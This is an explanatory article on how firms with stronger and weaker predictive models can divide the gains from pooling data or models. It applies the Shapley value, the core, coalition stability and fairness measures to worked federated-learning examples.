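# Dividing the gains fairly when firms with stronger and weaker predictive models pool their work

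## Why unequal firms pool their models, and the game theory needed to judge the terms

In a model pool, several firms combine their data, models or predictions so that each can predict better than it would alone. Hospitals can pool to estimate how well a procedure works, banks to catch fraud, and drug makers to predict which compounds are worth testing. Such firms rarely start out equal. A large hospital with decades of records learns little from a small clinic's few hundred records, while the clinic learns a great deal from the hospital. Neither can make the other join, so they have to agree on whether to pool, what each side brought, and what each side gets back in money or in a better model. Cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what groups can achieve and how their members might divide it, makes these questions precise.

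Membership is voluntary, and members pay for computing, networking and legal compliance. Organisations join only if the shared model beats the one they already have, according to *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (2026). *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) adds that when everyone receives the same final model, a firm may hold back effort for fear that others will free-ride.

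People who run such projects report similar trouble. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of pools between organisations. One, who works for an infrastructure provider, described the main bottlenecks as "organizational or contractual rather than technical". The paper lists ensuring fair contributions and convincing organisations to join among the barriers. The remedy it lists for unequal contributions is to require similar amounts of training data from everyone, which would shut out the small firms that have the most to gain.

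### What firms can pool

A predictive model is a rule that turns what a firm knows about a case into a guess about its outcome. Training sets the rule's adjustable numbers, called parameters, so that its guesses fit past cases. Prediction error measures how far the guesses are from the true outcomes, usually as an average of squared differences. The stronger firm is the one whose model has the lower error when each firm trains alone, usually because it has more data.

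The most obvious approach is to pool the raw data in one place and train one model on it. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) point out in *Model-sharing Games* that hospitals often can't do this because of privacy, incompatible records or the size of the data.

The second option is to pool parameters and leave the data where they are. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named this federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, but the procedure is much the same between companies. A central server sends every participant the current model. Each participant trains it further on its own records and sends back only the update. The server then averages the results, weighting each participant by its number of records, and starts the next round.

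A firm that joins and keeps its data at home can still reveal some of it through the updates it shares. McMahan and colleagues note that for some simple language models, an update reveals exactly which words a user typed. Firms also can't always get a good model by averaging finished ones. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. Firms that want to average neural networks therefore do best to train them from the same starting parameters.

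Firms can also keep their data and parameters private and pool only their predictions. Each firm runs its own model on the same case, and the pool combines the results. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, treat such an ensemble as a game in which the models are the players and the payoff is the money their predictions earn.

### Three firms, one of them strong

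Donahue and Kleinberg give an example in which firms A and B hold 5 observations each and firm C holds 25. Each firm wants to estimate one number, such as the average outcome among its own customers. Within a firm, observations scatter around the true average with a variance of 10. The true averages also differ from firm to firm, with a variance of 1, because the firms serve somewhat different customers. Averaging n observations divides the noise variance by n, so A and B on their own each have an expected error of 10/5 = 2, and C has 10/25 = 0.4.

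Now suppose the firms that pool use uniform averaging, that is, they build one shared model in which each firm's parameters count in proportion to its data. Donahue and Kleinberg calculated these errors:

| Who pools | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| B and C | 2 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All three | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

When B and C pool, B's error falls by 0.28 and C's by 0.01. When all three pool, the errors of the weak firms, A and B, fall by 0.45 each, and C's ends up slightly higher than when it worked alone. Pooling gives C 35 observations instead of 25, which lowers the noise in its estimate from 0.40 to about 0.29. But the observations from A and B describe other customers and pull the estimate away from C's own average, which adds about 0.12 to C's error.

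C would therefore refuse the three-way pool as it stands, because the pool violates individual rationality, the condition that no firm ends up worse off than it would be alone. The example is simplified, and real firms would have to estimate the two variances before they could draw up such a table. Still, it shows the problem that the pool helps A and B a lot but gives C no reason to join unless the terms change.

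### Games with payments and games without

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a description of what each group of them, called a coalition, can achieve. All the players together form the grand coalition. If the players can pay one another, a single number is enough to describe what a coalition can achieve. The value function, v(S), gives that number for each coalition S and is zero for the empty coalition. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007), an encyclopedia article, and most textbooks call it the characteristic function.

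The basic theory assumes that outsiders cannot affect what a coalition gets. This assumption is harmless for hospitals in different cities but less so for firms that sell to the same customers.

If firms cannot pay each other, a coalition's value cannot be summed up in one number, because A cannot pass its gain to C. We then have to list what each member gets in each coalition. Hedonic games are a simple case, in which a player cares only about who else is in its group. The idea goes back to Greenberg and Dreze's *Hedonic Coalitions* (1980). Donahue and Kleinberg apply it to pools in which a firm's only reward is its own lower error, and ask which groupings are stable. Greenberg and Dreze had found that, in games in which players care which group they belong to, reaching an outcome that nobody could improve on without hurting somebody else may require transfers between coalitions. A ban on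 payments can therefore prevent firms from achieving some of the possible gains.

Turning the three-firm example into a game with payments requires putting a price on errors. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a perfect model would earn a firm €300,000 a year and that every 0.01 of error costs it €1,000. In thousands of euros, B alone earns 100 and C alone earns 260. If B and C pool, B's model earns 128 and C's earns 261, so v({B, C}) = 389. That is 29 more than they earn separately, and B gets 28 of the 29 before any payment between them.

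### The Shapley value

In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Lloyd Shapley proposed a general rule for dividing gains such as the 29 to be split between B and C. If the firms join one at a time, each adds some value to the group already there. A firm's share is the average of what it adds over all possible orders of arrival.

For two firms there are two orders. If B comes first it gets 100, and C then adds 289. If C comes first it gets 260, and B then adds 129. The averages are 114.5 for B and 274.5 for C. In symbols:

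$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(\{B\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[v(\{B,C\}) - v(\{C\})\big] = v(\{B\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[v(\{B,C\}) - v(\{B\}) - v(\{C\})\big]$$

So each firm gets what it would have earned alone plus half the surplus. Since B's improved model already brings in 128, B pays C 13.5.

The surplus disappears if either firm stays away, so the two get equal shares of it. With two firms, this happens however unequal they are. The split may look generous to C, whose model barely improved, or stingy, since C brought five times as much data. A split in proportion to standalone earnings would have given C about 21 of the 29. The payment works like a licence fee for something the owner can copy and still keep. Ferrer, Owen and Valognes (2011), in *Endogenous Coalitions Formations Through Technology Transfers and Fair Prices*, used a variant of the Shapley value to price such licences between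 rivals with unequal technologies.

For any number of firms n, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where N is the set of all firms and |S| is the number of firms in S. The square bracket holds what firm i adds to group S. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. To use the formula one needs v for every possible group, and the number of groups roughly doubles with each new firm, as Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, stress. Three firms make seven coalitions. Twenty make more than a million, and each may need a model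 of its own.

Why this average and not some other? Shapley started from conditions that a fair division ought to meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. In the usual modern form there are four:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to v(N), so the firms divide the whole value of the grand coalition and nothing more.
- Symmetry: two firms that add the same amount to every group get the same. A and B, with 5 observations each, must come out equal.
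- Null player: a firm that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the firms pool for two separate tasks, say sales forecasts and fraud detection, each firm's payment for both together is the sum of its payments for each.

Some accounts list only three axioms. Sobolev's Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, *Shapley value*, gives the original version, in which the efficiency condition includes the null-player condition.

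The first three conditions are easy to defend to a board of directors. Linearity is harder to defend, and Serrano regards it as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of fairness. But in 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young derived the Shapley value without linearity or the null-player condition. He kept efficiency and symmetry, and required instead that a player receive the same amount in any two games in which it makes the same marginal contributions.

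None of these conditions requires that a firm do better inside the pool than outside it. Rozemberczki and colleagues illustrate the formula with three players who can earn 7, 11 and 14 alone, 18, 21 or 23 in pairs, and 25 all together. The Shapley values, about 5.3, 8.3 and 11.3, add up to 25, but every player would earn more alone. This is a result of the game itself, in which the three earn a total of 32 separately and only 25 together. The formula divides v(N) whatever its size, so the Shapley values alone don't show whether the pool was worth forming.

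### The core

The core supplies that warning. It is the set of divisions under which no coalition could get more by leaving. Write x<sub>i</sub> for what firm i receives. A division is in the core if

$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \ \text{ for every coalition } S$$

For a coalition of one firm, the inequality is individual rationality. The other inequalities extend the same requirement to pairs, triples and so on. The economist Francis Edgeworth had the idea in 1881 and called such outcomes "final settlements"; Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in the 1950s.

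In the game between B and C, the core contains every split of the 389 that gives B at least 100 and C at least 260. Either firm could keep the entire surplus of 29, and the other still wouldn't gain by leaving. The Shapley value is the midpoint of that range, but every other split in the range meets the definition of the core equally well.

With three players the core can be empty. Serrano's example is a majority vote in which any two of three players can win a prize of 1, and a player alone wins nothing. For a division to be in the core, each pair must receive at least 1. Adding up these three inequalities counts every player twice, so the total would have to be at least 1.5. There is only 1 to share, so some pair can always do better on its own. In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Shapley separately proved a theorem that generalizes this argument. Suppose each player divides its time among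 the coalitions it belongs to, and each coalition produces in proportion to the time its members spend in it together. The core is non-empty exactly when no such timetable yields more than the grand coalition does.

With the invented prices and uniform averaging, the three firms fail this test too. Their shared model would earn 145 for A, 145 for B and 259 for C, or 549 in all. But A and B can make 300 as a pair and C can make 260 alone, for a total of 560, so no division of the 549 can give both the pair and C at least as much as they could make separately. The firms would have to build something better than one averaged model, or accept a looser standard such as the least core, which makes the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible.

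For one class of games the difficulty never arises. Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, state the definition compactly: a game is convex if

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \ \le\ v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T) \qquad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T \text{ and } i \notin T$$

A game is convex if each firm adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. Shapley proved in *Cores of convex games* (1971) that the core of such a game is never empty and contains the Shapley value.

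Suppose the firms join one at a time in a fixed order, and each is paid what it adds. When a member of any coalition S joins, the earlier members of S are already there, perhaps with some outsiders. By convexity, the outsiders never lower what the new member adds. The members of S together therefore receive at least v(S), so no coalition has a reason to leave. This holds for every order, so it also holds for the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value.

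Firms can't assume the game is convex, because extra data often help less the more one already has. In the example, B adds 200 to A alone but only 160 to A and C together, so the game is not convex. Convexity guarantees that the Shapley value lies in the core. Without convexity it may still lie there, but someone has to check that it does.

The check is needed because the two tools serve different purposes and can give conflicting results. Serrano presents the Shapley value as a normative answer, in which those who contribute more to the groups they join should get more, and the core as a prediction of which agreements will last when players are free to regroup. In a parliament of 100 seats where one party has 35 and five others have 13 each, and where 51 votes pass a law, the Shapley value gives the large party a third of the power and each small one 2/15. The core is empty, because whatever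 the parties agree on, some majority can do better by breaking the agreement. A strong firm bargaining over a pool can be in the same position as the large party, with a well-defined fair share but no guarantee that any agreement to pay it will last.

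## Pooling without payments: which firms join, and how unequal their errors remain

If A, B and C cannot pay one another, there is no money to divide using the Shapley value or the core, and firms can only compare the errors they would have in different pools. Donahue and Kleinberg work out the exact error each firm can expect in each possible pool. An upper limit on the error would be easier to derive but not precise enough. In the three-firm example, C's decision depends on a difference of 0.01.

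### Noise against bias

Firm j has n<sub>j</sub> observations. The average variance of observations within a firm is μ (10 in the example), and the variance of the true means between firms is σ² (1 in the example). A firm knows how much data it has, but not whether its true mean is typical or far from the other firms' means.

A firm that trains alone has an expected error of μ/n<sub>j</sub>, all of it noise. Under uniform averaging, a member of a coalition S with N observations in total has an expected error of

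$$\text{err}_j(S) = \frac{\mu}{N} + \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_{i \neq j} n_i^2 + (N-n_j)^2}{N^2}$$

where i runs over the members of S. The first term is noise, which shrinks as the pool grows. The second is bias, the price of estimating firm j's mean partly from other firms' customers. It has two parts because two things can go wrong. The other firms may be untypical, which matters less when the outside data come from many small firms whose peculiarities cancel (the sum of squares). Firm j may itself be untypical, and no number of partners cures that (the squared total).

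When all three firms pool, A's noise falls from 2 to 0.29. A takes on 1.27 of bias, because six-sevenths of the data behind its new model come from other firms' customers, but its total error still falls. C takes on much less bias, but it had little noise to remove.

Bias of this kind also appears in real data. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) trained classifiers on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, using training sets of fixed size drawn from two sources in varying proportions. Over 100 repetitions, error on the first source's data fell steadily as that source's share of the training set rose.

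Whether pooling pays depends mainly on the ratio μ/σ², which is 10 observations in the example. A firm with exactly that much data has as much noise in its own estimate as there is variance between firms. If M firms all hold n observations, the error formula reduces to

$$\frac{\mu}{Mn} + \sigma^2\,\frac{M-1}{M}$$

Each firm's error falls with every new member if n is below μ/σ² and rises if n is above it. Three firms with 5 observations each would cut their errors from 2 to 1.33 by pooling. Three firms with 25 each would double their errors, from 0.4 to 0.8. In *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) derived an error formula for linear models that has the same form when firms are of equal size. They conclude that an extra participant can make the shared model better or worse, depending on how different the participants'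 data are.

With two firms of unequal size, the formula has a consequence that is easy to miss: uniform averaging either helps both or harms both. Setting each firm's pooled error below its error alone gives the same condition for the two of them,

$$\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2} > \frac{2\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

For B and C, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.2, so both gain. If A also joins, C no longer gains, because with both weak firms in the pool it would need to hold fewer than 20 observations, and it holds 25.

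### Letting each firm weight the pool for itself

Uniform averaging gives C a model in which C's own data count for 71%. C would be better off with a model that gave its own data more weight, and the firms don't all have to use the same model. Donahue and Kleinberg analyse two ways of tailoring the model to each firm.

In coarse-grained averaging, the pool still builds one shared model, but each firm then blends it with its own:

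$$\text{tailored model} = w_j \cdot \text{own model} + (1-w_j) \cdot \text{shared model}$$

Firm j picks the weight w<sub>j</sub> that minimises its expected error. In the example, the best weight is about 0.42 for A and B and 0.52 for C. Each firm can do the blending on its own premises because it needs only the shared model from the others.

Personalised averaging, which Donahue and Kleinberg call fine-grained federation, goes further by giving each firm its own model, with a separate weight on every member's parameters. A short argument leads to the best weights, although they look complicated in the papers.

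Take the other firms' averages as estimates of the typical firm's mean. Firm i's average misses that target with variance

$$V_i = \sigma^2 + \frac{\mu}{n_i}$$

because firm i may be untypical (σ²) and its data are noisy (μ/n<sub>i</sub>). In the example V is 3 for A and B and 1.4 for C. C's average is therefore only about twice as good a guide to the typical firm as B's, although C has five times the data. Uniform averaging would count it five times as heavily.

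The best combination weights each average by 1/V<sub>i</sub>. Firm j then has to allow for being untypical itself, which adds another σ². So firm j has two independent estimates of its own mean. Its own data have error a, and everything the other firms provide has error b:

$$a = \frac{\mu}{n_j}, \qquad b = \sigma^2 + \frac{1}{\sum_{i \neq j} 1/V_i}$$

Combining the two in the best proportions gives

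$$\text{err}_j = \frac{ab}{a+b}$$

For A, a is 2 and b is 1.95, so the error is 0.989. For C, a is 0.4 and b is 2.5, so the error is 0.345. Since ab/(a+b) is always smaller than a, every firm gains from joining, however much data it already has.

Firm j puts a weight of b/(a+b) on its own data, so its error after pooling is its error alone multiplied by that weight. In A's personalised model, about half the weight is on A's data, a third on C's and a sixth on B's. In C's, 86% is on its own data and 7% each on A's and B's. Pooling therefore reduces C's error by 14% and the weak firms' errors by just over half.

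| Who pools, and how | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 2 | 0.400 |
| A and B, uniform | 1.500 | 1.500 | 0.400 |
| All three, uniform | 1.551 | 1.551 | 0.408 |
| A and B, personalised | 1.333 | 1.333 | 0.400 |
| B and C, personalised | 2 | 1.091 | 0.364 |
| All three, coarse-grained | 1.014 | 1.014 | 0.345 |
| All three, personalised | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.345 |

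Most of the improvement comes from letting each firm weight its own data separately. Going from coarse-grained to personalised averaging lowers the weak firms' errors by only 0.025 more. It doesn't change C's error, because C's partners are the same size and should get equal weight anyway.

### Which groupings hold together

A grouping is core-stable if no set of firms would all do better by forming a pool together. Individual stability is weaker and requires only that no single firm wants to move to another pool whose members would all accept it.

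Under uniform averaging, C would most like to pool with just one of the weak firms, A or B. But A and B each do better with the other than with C, so the only stable outcome is for A and B to pool and C to stay out. This suits the weak firms as well as it suits C, because adding C to their pool would raise their errors slightly.

The general results depend on how the firms average:

| Averaging method | All firms the same size | Small firms and large firms |
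|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All together if n is below μ/σ²; all alone if n is above it | All together is core-stable if every firm is below μ/σ²; all alone if every firm is above it; if the sizes lie on both sides, some individually stable grouping exists |
| Coarse-grained | All together | Either all together, or the small firms in one pool and the large ones in another |
| Personalised | All together | All together |

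The example falls in the most difficult case, uniform averaging with sizes on both sides of the threshold. Donahue and Kleinberg give an efficient procedure that finds an individually stable grouping in this case, but they show that the grouping may not be core-stable. A guarantee that some stable grouping exists is still useful, since many games of this type have no stable grouping. Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, trained image classifiers for different groupings of participants. When the members of each group split its surplus equally, three of the five test cases had no grouping that every participant was content to stay in.

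With coarse-grained averaging, no firm prefers to work alone, because it can always gain a little by putting some weight on the shared model. But several firms can still do better by leaving together. In one of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, three firms have 30 observations each and a fourth has 300. If all four pool, each small firm's error is 0.280, but it would be 0.278 if the three pooled without the large firm. The large firm has 77% of the weight in the shared model, and a small firm can reduce the weight it puts on the whole model but not on the large firm's part alone. Personalised averaging lets it do that, and its error in the four-way pool drops to 0.269.

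Under personalised averaging, a firm in the grand coalition can give some members a weight of zero, which reproduces the model it would have had in any smaller coalition. It therefore can't do better anywhere else, and the grand coalition is the only core-stable grouping.

Some pools may insist on a single shared model, perhaps because they have to validate or certify it, but they can still change how much weight each firm's contribution gets. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* describes a way to do this without payments. Each firm subtracts its own contribution from the shared model, mixes it back in at different weights, and measures the accuracy on held-back data. It then tells the server how accuracy changes with the weight and the lowest accuracy it will accept. The server looks for weights that keep every firm above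 its minimum. The method relies on firms to report truthfully.

In the three-firm example, reweighting can satisfy individual rationality. If C counts for 75% of the shared model and A and B for 12.5% each, C's error is 0.38 and A and B's errors are 1.63 each, so all three do better than alone. But A and B can each get 1.5 by pooling without C. No set of weights in a single shared model gives C an error below 0.4 and both A and B errors below 1.5, so reweighting can't stop A and B from leaving as a pair.

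### What selfish grouping costs

A regulator or a trade association might care less about who pools with whom than about the total error. Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, ask how much worse that total can be when firms group themselves under uniform averaging. They weight each firm's error by its number of observations, so that the total for a grouping is

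$$\sum_{S} \left[\, \mu + \sigma^2 \left( N_S - \frac{\sum_{i \in S} n_i^2}{N_S} \right) \right]$$

with one bracket for each pool S, a firm on its own counting as a pool of one. Every pool costs μ once, whatever its size. Merging two pools therefore saves μ in noise and adds bias. In the example the total is 30 if nobody pools, 28.3 if B and C do, 25.7 if all three do, and 25 if A and B pool and C stays out. The stable grouping is also the best one.

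In general, the grouping with the lowest total error can be found by starting with every firm alone and adding firms to a single pool, from the smallest upwards, until the next firm would raise its own error by joining. In the example, A and B join and C stays out. This works because, in this game, a firm working alone would lower its own error by joining a pool exactly when its joining would lower the total error.

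Conflict arises when a firm switches pools without considering the partners it leaves behind. Donahue and Kleinberg give an example with firms of 1, 8 and 15 observations. Total error, weighted by each firm's number of observations, is lowest when the two smaller firms pool. But the smallest firm can lower its error from 2.69 to 2.38 by joining the largest, whose error also falls. The middle firm is then left alone, and its error rises from 1.14 to 1.25. The switch raises the weighted total by less than half a percent.

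The price of anarchy is the total error of the worst stable grouping divided by the lowest possible total. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that it never exceeds 9 in this setting. In a stable grouping, no firm has more error than it would have alone, μ/n<sub>j</sub>, and for all but the smallest firms, no pool could cut that error by more than half. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 2 for firms the size of A, B and C. The factor of 9 is needed only for firms with very little data, whose errors can vary much more from pool to pool.

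The ratio is exactly 1 if every firm has at least μ/σ² observations. If every firm has at most that many, the grand coalition is both optimal and core-stable. By contrast, Donahue and Kleinberg show that the fixed policies "everyone stays alone" and "everyone pools" can each be arbitrarily many times worse than the best grouping. Voluntary grouping is therefore fairly safe for this kind of pool, at least compared with a rule that ignores who the members are.

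These results assume that the amount of data is fixed. If firms can choose how much data to collect for the pool, the bound no longer holds. Procaccia and colleagues describe two firms that each need to learn about two kinds of case, where each firm sees mostly one kind and rarely the other. If each firm labels one example, together they will probably cover both kinds. But there is also an equilibrium in which one firm labels nothing and the other keeps labelling until it finds a case of the kind it rarely sees. In other instances, even the equilibrium with the fewest labelled examples requires more than full cooperation does, by a factor that grows without limit as the firms demand more accuracy.

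Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, reach a similar result for firms that pay different prices for data. They prove that under any nontrivial set of rules, the worst-case loss grows with the square root of the number of firms. The bound of 9 therefore best suits firms that already produce data in the course of business, such as patient records or past bookings.

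### Two standards for unequal errors

Even in the personalised pool, which all three firms want to join, A's error is nearly three times C's. Whether that is unfair depends on why A has less data. Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, compare two hospitals. If the smaller one has few records because it has always been short of money, a fair pool might bring the two error rates close together. If the hospitals are equally well off and one has spent much more of its budget on collecting data, equal errors would not reward that effort.

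They turn each view into a definition. A pool meets egalitarian fairness at level λ if no member's error is more than λ times another's:

$$\frac{\text{err}_i}{\text{err}_j} \le \lambda \quad \text{for all members } i, j$$

Proportional fairness compares errors with data. A firm with a fifth of the data should have five times the error. For a weaker firm i and a stronger firm j, the parameter α measures the departure from that rule:

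$$\text{err}_i \le \alpha \cdot \frac{n_j}{n_i} \cdot \text{err}_j$$

An α below 1 means that the weaker firm does better than it would under proportionality. A pool of unequal firms can't give them both equal errors and proportional errors, so the members have to choose one standard or a compromise between them. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues, 2022) uses "proportional" in a different sense. It calls a model proportionally fair if no change to it would raise the members' average percentage gain. This definition comes from Nash's theory of bargaining and doesn't depend on how much data each member contributed.

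On the egalitarian side, Donahue and Kleinberg prove a limit on how far apart errors can be. If the strongest member has at most c times μ/σ² observations, then no error in the pool is more than 2c + 1 times another. The limit holds for uniform and for personalised averaging. If C pools with a firm that has almost no data, for example, C's error stays at about 0.4. The tiny firm in effect uses C's model, so its error is C's 0.4 plus 2σ², one σ² for each firm's distance from the typical mean. The total is 2.4, six times C's error, which matches the limit because c is 2.5 here and 2c + 1 is 6. The proof shows that pairing a large firm with a very small one is the worst case, and that the ratio can come arbitrarily close to the limit.

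This limit doesn't help A and B, because their errors are only five times C's before anyone pools. It matters when the firms are more unequal. On its own, a firm with a single observation has 25 times C's error, but in a pool with C the ratio falls to 5.8 under uniform averaging and to 5 under personalised averaging. The limit rises as the strongest firm gains observations, and would be 51 if C had 250.

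| Arrangement | A's error divided by C's | α |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pools | 5 | 1 |
| All three, uniform | 3.8 | 0.76 |
| All three, personalised | 2.9 | 0.57 |

When firms work alone, their errors are exactly proportional, since each is μ divided by the firm's data. An α below 1 therefore also means that pooling has narrowed the initial gap between them. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that personalised averaging never gives an α above 1. This is because, in the earlier formula, each firm's error after pooling is its error alone multiplied by the weight it puts on its own data. A weaker firm relies less on its own data, so pooling reduces its error by a larger fraction. The weight is 0.49 for A and 0.86 for C, and 0.49 divided by 0.86 gives the 0.57 in the table.

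Uniform averaging has a weaker guarantee, that α is at most 1 in any pool that satisfies individual rationality. Donahue and Kleinberg give the example of a firm with 6 observations and a partner whose size varies. If the partner has 20 observations, both firms gain and α is 0.96. At 30, α is exactly 1 and neither firm gains or loses. At 40, α is 1.03, and the partner's error is 0.251, slightly higher than the 0.25 it would have alone. So a uniform pool can treat a weaker firm worse than proportionally only if some member would be better off outside it. But a firm may want to leave even when α is well below 1, as C does in the three-firm uniform pool.

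These results favour the weaker firms, and a strong firm that worked for its data could reasonably object. In the personalised pool, proportional errors would put A and B at 1.72 when C has 0.345, but they get 0.989. C also gains, but much less, and the pool cannot make up the difference without payments or deliberately unequal models. In *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues make a related objection to egalitarian measures, that it is unfair for participants with good data to give up performance because others have poor data. Personalised averaging mostly avoids that objection because C gives up nothing in expectation, though C could still complain that A and B get more of the gain.

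### Where the model is too simple

Under personalised averaging every firm gains on average, but C gains only a little. Because the weights suit a typical firm, C would do worse with its personalised model than alone if its true mean lay more than about two standard deviations from the typical one, and C cannot tell in advance from the model whether it does. C would also lose on average if the true variance between firms, σ², were about three times the estimate used to set the weights. A and B could tolerate much larger departures from these assumptions, since pooling halves their errors. A cautious strong firm would want to test the pooled model on data it had held back before relying on it.

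In these formulas, firms differ only in how much data they have. A thousand carefully checked records count the same as a thousand careless ones, and a firm that covers a rare group of customers gets no credit for it. The formulas also measure harm by squared error, so guessing too high is as bad as guessing too low by the same amount. That may suit a booking site forecasting demand, but it suits a hospital poorly if a missed diagnosis is much worse than a false alarm. Donahue and Kleinberg extend the results from single averages to linear regression, provided that each firm has many more observations than the model has parameters, a condition that large neural networks usually don't meet.

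Experiments with neural networks suggest that personalisation still helps, though less reliably than in the theory. One difficulty is that training takes time. In *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault (2026) simulated pools of image classifiers and compared each member, round by round, with what it could have achieved alone, taking the costs of participation into account. After 200 rounds, between 79% and 100% of the members were still worse off overall than they would have been alone.

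Under their remedy, members agree in advance to a fixed warm-up period in which losses don't count, and each member trains a private final layer on top of the shared network. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with data spread very unevenly among the members, an average of 88% of members did at least as well as alone in each round after the warm-up, compared with 14% without the remedy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with equally uneven data, the remedy raised the figure to only 43%, because some members could already classify their own images perfectly and had nothing to gain from pooling. In Donahue and Kleinberg's formulas, by contrast, every firm still has some noise to remove, however much data it has.

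The firms also don't compete, so C's gain or loss depends only on its own error, and it isn't hurt when A and B improve much more. If the three sold to the same customers, C might well refuse a pool that made its own model 14% better and its rivals' twice as good.

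## Measuring what each group of firms can achieve together

The Shapley value and the core both require a value function, so A, B and C first have to agree on one. In the three-firm example, one reasonable choice gives C, the strong firm, 27% of the total, and another gives it 67%.

### Two ways to count

The most direct measure of what a group achieves is the total reduction in its members' errors. If A and B pool by personalised averaging, each firm's error falls from 2 to 1.333, so the pair is worth the total reduction of 1.333. A firm on its own is worth zero, however good its model is, because its error hasn't changed.

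Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, measure the data instead, by information gain. Training on data makes a model's parameters less uncertain, and the drop in uncertainty is the data's value. If H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, θ the parameters and D<sub>S</sub> the data of coalition S, then

$$v(S) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid D_S)$$

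For a simple version of the example, suppose that all three firms share one true average and that, before anyone has data, the uncertainty about it has a variance of 1. Observations scatter with a variance of 10, as before. Precision, which is one divided by the variance, then starts at 1 and rises by a tenth with each observation. The entropy of a normal distribution falls by half the logarithm of the factor by which precision rises, so a coalition with N observations has

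$$v(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{N}{10}\right)$$

| | Total reduction in errors | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 0 | 0.203 |
| C alone | 0 | 0.626 |
| A and B | 1.333 | 0.347 |
| C with A, or C with B | 0.945 | 0.693 |
| All three | 2.078 | 0.752 |
| Shapley value of A, and of B | 0.757 | 0.122 |
| Shapley value of C | 0.563 | 0.507 |
| C's share | 27% | 67% |

C is equally likely to join first, second or third. Measured by error reduction, it adds 0, 0.945 or 0.745, an average of 0.563. Measured by information, it adds 0.626, 0.490 or 0.405, an average of 0.507.

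The two measures give opposite answers mainly because the first gives C no credit for what it already knows. C's error is low before pooling, so it has little room to improve. A and B have a lot of room, and the Shapley value credits them with their own improvement as well as the help they give. When B joins A, the total rises by 1.333 and B gets all the credit, although half the rise is the fall in B's own error. Information gain counts the knowledge in the pool once, no matter how many firms benefit from it, and C alone supplies most of that knowledge.

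Assuming that all firms share one true average also raises C's share. If true averages instead differ between firms with a variance of 1, as in the earlier error formulas, and value is measured as information about the typical firm's average, C's share drops to 51%. This is because C's 25 observations then describe only one firm.

C can fairly object to the first measure, error reduction. Pooling with C would lower A's error by 0.909, while pooling with B would lower it by only 0.667, yet B gets a higher Shapley value than C. A and B could answer that there would be no gain to share without their large errors. Error reduction is the right measure for deciding whether to form the pool, but a poor measure of who supplied the knowledge, because it adds up the members' gains.

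### Whose test cases count

The third candidate is accuracy on an agreed test set. The pool trains a model for each coalition and scores it on cases not used in training. This measures what firms want from a model, and it works for any type of model. Sim and colleagues would prefer it to information gain if all the firms could agree on the test cases, but consider agreement unlikely. They imagine two private hospitals pooling data to predict diabetes. One cares most about accuracy for women and the other about accuracy for young patients, so any mix of patients in the test set favours one of them. Chen (2020), in *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning*, adds that it is hard to collect test cases that represent future use, and that the agency running the pool may not have access to any test cases.

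The stakes are easy to see in the example. Suppose that a guess made without any data has an error of 5 (an invented figure), and that a coalition's value is how far below 5 its best model for the test customers comes. The Shapley shares then depend heavily on who those customers are:

| Test cases come from | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's customers | 49% | 14% | 37% |
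| C's customers | 13% | 13% | 74% |
| All three firms equally | 25% | 25% | 51% |
| All three in proportion to their data | 18% | 18% | 65% |

A and B hold the same amount of data, but in the first row A gets more than three times B's share because only A's data describe the customers in the test. In the mixed rows, linearity makes each firm's value a weighted average of its values on the separate tests. The weights therefore affect each firm's share, so the firms have to negotiate them too.

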